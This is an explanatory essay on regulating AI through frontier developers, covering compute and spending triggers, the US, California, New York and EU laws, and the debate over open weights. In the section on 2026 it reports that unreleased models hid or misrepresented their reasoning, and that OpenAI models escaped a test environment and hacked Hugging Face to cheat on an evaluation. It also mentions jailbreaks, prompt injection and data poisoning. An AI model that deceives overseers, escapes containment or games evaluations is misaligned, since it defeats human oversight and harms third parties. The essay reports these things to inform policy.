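# The Limits of Regulating AI Through Frontier Developers Alone

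## What the frontier-developer approach assumes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The frontier-developer approach, also called the frontier-lab theory of governance, holds that regulating these few companies is enough to govern the most serious AI risks, including help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human control. Since 2023 it has shaped an American executive order, bills and laws in several US states, and a British election promise. Whether it is sound depends on how a model gets from the company that trains it to the people who use it, and on who can still control it along the way.

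### From training run to user

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. During training, a cluster of specialised chips runs huge amounts of text through the model, which predicts each next word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run, copy and alter the model without asking the company that made it.

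Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training, including any reasoning it does before answering. Using a model once costs a tiny fraction of what training it cost, so many more people can afford to misuse a powerful model than to build one.

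After the main training run, developers fine-tune their models, which means training them further on a smaller and more selective set of data. They do this to make the models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Other people can fine-tune models too, for their own purposes. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model, hoping to recreate ChatGPT. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is a form of distillation. The copy was less capable than the original, but the price gives an idea of how cheap the later stages of training can be.

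Someone then has to host the model, which means loading its weights onto servers and answering requests. A downstream developer may build a product on the model, such as a research tool for lawyers. A law firm that adopts the tool is its deployer, and a lawyer who types a question into it is the user. A model can gain abilities at these later stages even if its weights don't change, for example when a product connects it to a search engine or lets it run code.

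The original developer's control over this chain depends on who can obtain the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

| Stage | Who controls it: closed model | Who controls it: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | The original developer | The original developer |
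| Fine-tuning | The developer, and customers it allows | Anyone with the weights and enough chips |
| Hosting | The developer or its cloud partners | Any company or person with suitable hardware |
| Product | Downstream developers, who can lose access | Downstream developers, subject at most to a licence |
| Use | Users, whom the developer can monitor and cut off | Users, whom the developer usually cannot see |

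A model's weights can also become public against its developer's wishes. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted them on several websites.

### Where a rule can attach

Every regulation needs a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a model or a company under the law. Model-based regulation uses a feature of the model, such as its training compute. Entity-based regulation uses a feature of the company, such as its revenue or its research spending. Use-based regulation depends on what people do with the model, so the law might impose duties on a system for sorting job applications that it doesn't impose on other uses of the same model. Legislators can combine these triggers. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's later law on frontier models, describes a compute threshold combined with a revenue threshold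 of $500 million.

The frontier-developer approach relies on features of models and companies, whereas British policy before 2024 focused on how AI was used. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace how successive governments left AI to existing regulators at the point of use, on the principle, stated in a 2022 policy paper, that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". That works fairly well when the regulator knows who the users are, as it does with hospitals and banks. But a general-purpose model also serves criminals who want help with a cyberattack, and they have no known address and no supervisor.

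### How the approach entered policy

That weakness in use-based rules is the starting point of the paper that gave the approach its standard form. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a group drawn from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They gave three reasons for treating such models differently from other software:

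- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, during training or after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use.
- Capabilities spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft.

They concluded from this that regulation had to begin with the developer, before release. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, which might eventually include licences to deploy or even to train the most dangerous models. The group acknowledged that, under its definition, a regulator must judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

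Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops held in the summer of 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier". It can mean the most capable AI models at a given time, or every model above a fixed level of risk. The two groups may be the same at first, but as the technology advances, more and more models will exceed that level of risk while lagging far behind the leaders. Toner and Fist thought the first group was the more workable target for frontier regulation, but that governments would still need some way to manage the risks from both.

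The US government adopted a version of the idea within months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests, but the order did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, so it already extended slightly beyond model developers.

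President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) is the formal notice to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Whether a model is covered depends on its performance on classified tests of cyber capability.

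California's legislature tried to require more than reporting. Its SB 1047, available in full as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Anyone who spent at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would also have become a developer with duties of their own.

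Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is to using size to choose which models to regulate, and the second is to regulating models rather than their uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert review Newsom then commissioned, defended thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" but urged lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric behind them if it stopped working.

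In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. Labour won, but the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, contained no AI bill. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and called for an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two and a half years after the manifesto, the pledged regulation is still not in place, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement before it introduces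 dedicated legislation at home.

### The five assumptions

These proposals differ a good deal in strictness, but they rest on the same five premises. Anderljung and colleagues listed some of these as open questions. Others are easy to miss because the argument seems complete even when they are left unstated.

1. **New severe risks appear first in the most capable models.** Performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can arrive abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of arithmetic with remainders, which language models could not do at smaller scales and then, past a certain size, could. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps really are. The theory needs only the ordering, in which the largest models get there before the others. If a skill such as designing a pathogen arrives in the same way, the place to look for it is the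 newest and largest model. The assumption concerns general-purpose models. A narrow drug-discovery program has already produced more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, known chemical weapons among them, and the group left such tools to more targeted laws.

2. **Only a few companies can build such models.** Belfield estimated in 2024 that governance could concentrate on five to ten companies. The argument is about money and electricity. If training compute grew as much again as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, a leading training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of power. No university, start-up or volunteer project could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars involved. Belfield was explicit that the case weakens if better algorithms cut the compute required, or if developers learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

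3. **The law can identify those companies in advance by a cheap measure.** Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after somebody has trained it. Compute is available earlier. Take a cluster at the size that the 2023 executive order made reportable, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running flat out, it would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶. Real clusters run below their maximum, so the job would take longer, but a company can do this sum before it switches anything on. The measure also spares small firms from having to prove that they are harmless. The worry, which Toner and Fist illustrate from banking, is that people adapt to thresholds: when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began splitting large payments into smaller ones.

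4. **The companies keep control of the capability after release.** By July 2026 the US government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. An instruction like that can work because a closed model runs where its developer can switch it off. Had Anthropic published the weights, the company could have taken down its own service and left every downloaded copy running. The drafters of SB 1047 evidently saw the difficulty, because the "full shutdown" in the bill extended only to copies "controlled by a developer". For Anderljung and colleagues control was partly something that regulation had to bring about, through better security against theft and through holding back open release of dangerous models until it was safe.

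5. **The companies are within the regulator's reach.** California is the easy case. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. A government without that advantage can try to regulate access to its market instead, on the theory that companies will follow its rules to keep its customers. Britain has been exploring something more direct. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had tabled a clause giving it power to inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever in the world they are based. Writing such a power into law is the easy part. Using it on a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country is much harder, and strict rules may also encourage companies to move away.

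These assumptions depend on one another. A compute threshold is a convenient trigger only while building a dangerous model takes a lot of compute, and having few developers helps a regulator only if they are within its reach. The number of companies that matter also depends on whether developers keep control of their models after release, because a published model lets people start from a capability they could never have afforded to create.

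### Necessary or sufficient

People use the term "frontier-developer approach" for two different claims. The weak claim is that regulating frontier developers is necessary, so a government that doesn't regulate them cannot manage the most serious risks, whatever else it does. The strong claim is that regulating them is sufficient, so a government that does it well needs to do little else to manage those risks.

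The weak claim requires much less. Suppose a company trains the first model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. At first, nobody outside the company has the model, and perhaps nobody outside knows what it can do. During this period, thieves could take the weights, and the company's own staff could already be using the model. Only rules that apply to the developer can address the risks at this stage. This is true even if rivals catch up a year later, provided the danger appeared first in a leading model and the government had some authority over the company.

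The strong claim requires all five assumptions to hold together for as long as the capability is dangerous. A frontier developer might obey every rule on the day of release, and the risk could still reach the public later through a modified copy or a cheaper imitation made by someone the law does not cover. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. A law that is sufficient when a model is released may therefore not remain sufficient.

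The people who first argued for regulating frontier developers did not make the strong claim. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and wanted companies that manufacture DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works no matter whose model a customer has used. Toner and Fist warned against treating frontier regulation as "a complete solution", mainly because discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems. A defender of the strong claim could accept that point, since the claim concerns only the most serious risks.

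A legislature makes the strong claim implicitly when it places its main duties on frontier developers and gives everyone further down the chain few or none. Newsom was objecting to that step when he spoke of false security. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that if millions of people, rather than a handful of companies, could one day afford to build frontier models, governments might need to put more effort into regulating how people use the models and into protecting society against dangerous uses they could no longer prevent.

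## The case for concentrating on the largest developers

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who make the most careful argument for concentrating on the largest developers, accept much of that objection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they propose that the law select companies by how much they spend on AI research, regardless of the size of their models. Dean Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office. Their proposal covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems and the new kinds of risk these may bring, and leaves systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces to other laws.

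### How a spending trigger would work

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording defines "covered" research as work on general-purpose models trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or beating typical human reasoning across many fields. A company becomes a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on that research in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending would cover a rich newcomer before it had finished its first model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a threshold for models. They think five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

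Once a company is covered, its duties apply to all its AI development. A model-based law, by contrast, requires a developer to report when it releases a new model, so someone has to decide what counts as new, and companies constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage their models. A covered company could avoid that question by reporting at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any model it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability or risk.

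Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. The lightest version they describe requires only disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the regulation of nuclear power stations, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

Advocates of a spending trigger argue that a law regulating any company whose model turns out to be dangerous would reward developers for not looking for dangers. A company that tested its models thoroughly and published the results would bring itself under regulation, while a careless rival would stay outside. This would be a bad incentive because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. A trigger based on research spending avoids the problem because it applies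 regardless of what a company learns about its models. It also works better than a compute threshold for models that gain much of their ability from extra reasoning after training.

A developer could try an obvious way around the rule by splitting its budget among several subsidiaries, each spending just under $1 billion. Other areas of law already address this tactic. Courts can look through a shell company to its owners, or pool the assets of related firms in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tests to work even better in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham restructuring would stand out. This seems right for deliberate evasion, but honest disputes over accounting would remain, particularly at companies that use the same chips and engineers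 for frontier models and other products.

### Banks and drugs

American law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time, but it regulates banks largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think there is a good reason for the difference. A drug takes years to develop, and little that the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory will make it more dangerous. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so supervisors examine the bank as a whole.

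On this view, a frontier developer is more like the bank. Hundreds of millions of people and businesses may depend on one AI system, and the threats to it keep changing. Users find new ways to talk a model out of its safeguards. Attackers hide instructions in web pages for AI agents to read, or plant material in the training data that makes a model malfunction later. A model that passed its safety tests in March may be unsafe in June even if its weights haven't changed, and only a company that is still monitoring it will notice.

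The comparison works well for closed models, which the developer keeps running after release, but badly for open-weight ones. An open-weight model is more like a drug that has left the factory, except that the buyer can also change the formula. A regulator that supervises only the developer won't learn what other people have since done to the model.

### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers come from how a developer conducts itself rather than from the features of any particular model. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that produces far more capable models, guards it badly, and a foreign government steals it. That government can now build powerful models of its own without having stolen or misused an existing one. A legislature could hardly list the dangerous methods in advance, since the list might give secrets away. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about insiders.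 A company that doesn't vet its staff may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and its managers may quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this.

Other risks arise from combining models. A company might own a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Both might pass if examined separately, but together they could pose a serious threat. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel may achieve what a single large one could, even if each used too little training compute to meet a regulatory threshold.

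The most important example is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model in its own work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a powerful model to trade on financial markets. They also imagine a model with aims its developers didn't intend, which the company nonetheless uses to train new models or to monitor its own security. The fault could then spread to systems that looked sound when the company first tested them. A rule about use might cover the trading, but it would have trouble covering the training, because the company has no customer and sells no product there.

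METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, has also moved toward assessing whole companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

### What happened inside the companies in 2026

When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, internal deployment was discussed mostly through thought experiments. There is now some evidence. METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, according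 to the findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his AI newsletter, thezvi, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People can misjudge their own speed, and a gain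 in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

For regulation, the most telling detail is that the evidence of Anthropic's acceleration depends on its internal models. From the public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but Mowshowitz points out that this argument fails once the internal models are added. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that most research happens inside the frontier companies, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge its speed.

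METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) depended on access that Anthropic chose to give, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version. The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public but a weak one to keep them from a government, which could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Relying on a developer's own account also has drawbacks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied too heavily on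 a staff survey.

Anthropic has its own rule for this situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments, defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI. In the filing for its stock-market listing, quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned investors that it might reach that level imminently. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought it probably already had. A statute could give such a definition legal force and require someone other than the company to decide whether the company has met it.

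Another concern is whether developers can control their models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought training should stop. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

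The sources are anonymous and the details of the tests are not public, so outsiders can't check how serious the failures were. But at least one failure affected systems outside the test environment. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Mills attributes the intrusion to unreleased models. It was one of several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, which METR has been investigating separately.

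Unreleased models harmed Hugging Face during a test it had no part in. Rules for deployers would not have helped, nor would a duty that begins when a model goes on sale. The voluntary American arrangement of June 2026, under which the government sees a model before other trusted partners do, may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. Only an obligation on the developer that applies during training and testing covers such a case.

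### How few companies there are

The argument so far assumes that a regulator can find nearly all of this activity in a few places. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, offers a rough test. It estimates how much computing power the leading developers had for research, training and serving customers, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

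| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total in operation | 12 to 16 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned roughly another third, but they used much of it to serve cloud customers or to select posts and adverts for their users. Epoch AI guessed that about half of the two companies' compute went to their frontier laboratories. On these figures, which it calls tentative, the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half of the world's total. It can be hard to separate a large company's spending on frontier AI from its other spending, but Google and Meta would both exceed $1 billion on any reasonable count.

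More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore outside these five companies. This was at least six million H100-equivalents, over three times what OpenAI had, so chips alone don't limit the frontier to the five. However, much of this capacity is already used for other work, including image generation, biology, robotics and running open-weight models. A newcomer would have to outbid the current users, and the price of renting chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026.

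The trend is towards the largest developers holding more of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and keep growing at those relative rates. Their share rises by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this naive because the leaders would run short of new chips to buy. It expects their growth to slow, their dominance to increase, or both. There are already signs of increasing dominance. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic one of its two giant data centres in Memphis and part of the other.

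These numbers support the assumption that few companies can build frontier models, and suggest that the assumption may become safer over the next few years. But they don't show that few companies can build dangerous models, because the table doesn't include developers with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute. Whether such a developer could build a dangerous model depends on how much compute a dangerous capability requires by then.

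### Entrenchment and power

As the leading developers acquire more compute, they become easier to supervise but also more powerful. Critics fear that regulation would add to this power. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams, so rules that require all three may protect them from smaller competitors.

A high spending threshold deals with most of this. Under the Carnegie proposal, a start-up spending $50 million a year would be exempt, and only its largest rivals would have to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the exemption would reduce the pressure towards industry concentration and let regulators focus their limited time and expertise on the companies that matter most. A firm approaching $1 billion in annual spending might hesitate to exceed the threshold, but by then it could afford to comply.

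By 2026, however, many critics were objecting to restrictions on open models. In July a group of technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to over-restrict these models. It eventually drew nearly 150 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open weights but favours chip controls, mandatory safety tests and action against distillation. The newspaper argued that these measures favour whoever already owns the compute. The high trigger only partly answers this objection, because it can exempt a small firm from safety tests but doesn't help one that can no longer buy chips or train on a stronger model's answers.

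The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the broader complaint that government would be choosing one kind of developer over another, harming innovation and liberty. That complaint applies to restrictions on open release, but not to disclosure duties for high-spending developers. A legislature can adopt the Carnegie trigger without restricting open models, but then it has to accept that regulated companies may publish models nobody can recall. Those who want the frontier-developer approach to be sufficient will be tempted to restrict open release as well, which would make the charge of favouritism much stronger.

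The dispute also involves money. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, a software company backed by a non-profit. Krikorian also disputes the safety case for closed models, arguing that a company can cut off users only through contracts with its own customers, and that the people defenders of closed models worry about "were never customers".

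That last claim goes too far. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. The company caught these customers because Claude ran on a system it could monitor. Still, a banned user can switch to an open model, so Krikorian is right that the power to revoke access has limits. The Hugging Face intrusion also supports the case for openness. When the platform's staff investigated, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

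Ball has since argued against open weights, partly on the ground that free models could remove the revenue that pays for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth the price, and that if customers switch, this is ordinary competition. The reply is sound economics. But the frontier-developer approach is easiest while a few rich companies stay well ahead, so its supporters have an awkward interest in those companies' continued success.

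There is also a political objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, and that this could matter a great deal if people come to depend on AI for most things. Keeping the strongest models inside their developers, as some people told Mills they would prefer, would make misuse by the public harder, but it would also leave a few executives in charge of abilities nobody else had. Governments can also pressure a handful of companies more easily than many. Washington's order to Anthropic in 2026 to suspend a model is reassuring to people worried about cyberattacks, but less so to a foreign hospital or ministry that had come to rely on the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open which kinds of regulation might make authoritarian capture more likely. Requiring these companies to disclose internal use would at least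 let outsiders know what they have, so that power would not keep concentrating unseen.

### Models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan are most troubled by the objection that their law would cover too little. Dangerous capabilities may spread until models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. They accept that regulating the largest developers may not be adequate then. But they maintain that it would still be necessary, because the leading companies would keep producing new risks that society would need to understand, such as more skilful deception during training.

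They write that "we do not have any very good answer" about the rest. A second law with a lower trigger might work if only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier were making the dangerous models, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close international cooperation. They most confidently endorse heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. With this concession, the best-known case for entity-based regulation supports the weak claim, that governing frontier developers is necessary, but not the strong one.

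One defense of concentrating on the largest developers is that the danger they pose is the most urgent. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, danielms (2026) argues that this danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. According to the post, current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start that process, and the smaller companies that use them lack the compute for the research, while the internal models at frontier companies are far ahead. The post concludes that the immediate task is to stop frontier development by law, which doesn't require a ban on open models. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

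METR's findings give this argument some support, because METR found the acceleration inside a frontier developer and attributed most of it to AI. The findings don't establish that the gap with open models is growing, which danielms thinks is probable, because METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag public closed models by about four months. That figure excludes models the companies haven't released, so the lag behind their internal models is presumably longer.

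Astral Codex Ten gives a different argument for a similar view of the takeover risk. If the leading companies learned to control their own systems, a lead of around six months would limit the threat from an open model that escaped control. That condition is hard to meet because, as the same essay says, nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe.

Both arguments concern AI that escapes human control. But a criminal who wants to break into a company's network needs only a model good enough for the job, and can wait a few months for it. Astral Codex Ten reported in the summer of 2026 that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

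## How the laws decide which developers are covered

The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, start with the amount of computation used to train a model instead of the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The two states then use a company's revenue to decide how much it must do. The laws cover different companies because their thresholds differ.

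### The state laws

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, sets out its definitions, which build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
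- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

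The legal definition of "frontier developer" is narrower than the term's ordinary meaning. A company could have one of the best models and still fall outside the definition because it trained the model with relatively little computing power.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff for reporting serious risks. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from its own internal use of models. Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services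 a summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Gluck notes that neither state requires any specific test. SB 53 does not give California the power to block a release.

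The law applies to open-weight models above the threshold, since "deploying" a model includes letting others copy and modify it, so a developer must publish its report before or when it releases the weights. The law does little after that. Its security provisions cover unreleased weights, and someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards has no duties unless they are also a frontier developer. Theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to tell California that a foreign government had stolen its weights.

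New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature rewrote it to use California's definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and exempts universities engaged in academic research. It also requires large frontier developers to register with the state, name their main owners and help pay for the office that supervises them.

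The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended definition drops this provision, so the Act now covers a company that copies a frontier model's abilities only if training its own model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The amendment also changed the test for a "large" developer from compute to revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and using it protects small firms, but it measures sales when the concern is what a company can build. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be in the lower tier in both states. It would also escape California's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would put the same laboratory under full supervision.

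Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Morrison Foerster's July alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits help with a weakness in the other two laws, which leave the state largely dependent on what companies write about themselves, but they don't cover companies outside the definition.

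### The European rule

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and gives the regulator more discretion. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities.

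That threshold is a tenth of California's, and it is only a presumption. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, test results, autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold as technology changes. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a change, but only the legislature can make it.

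Once a model is in the class, its provider must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's basic documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk. A provider's revenue affects the size of a fine but not whether these rules apply.

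| Law | Who comes under it | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports, a published risk framework for large developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
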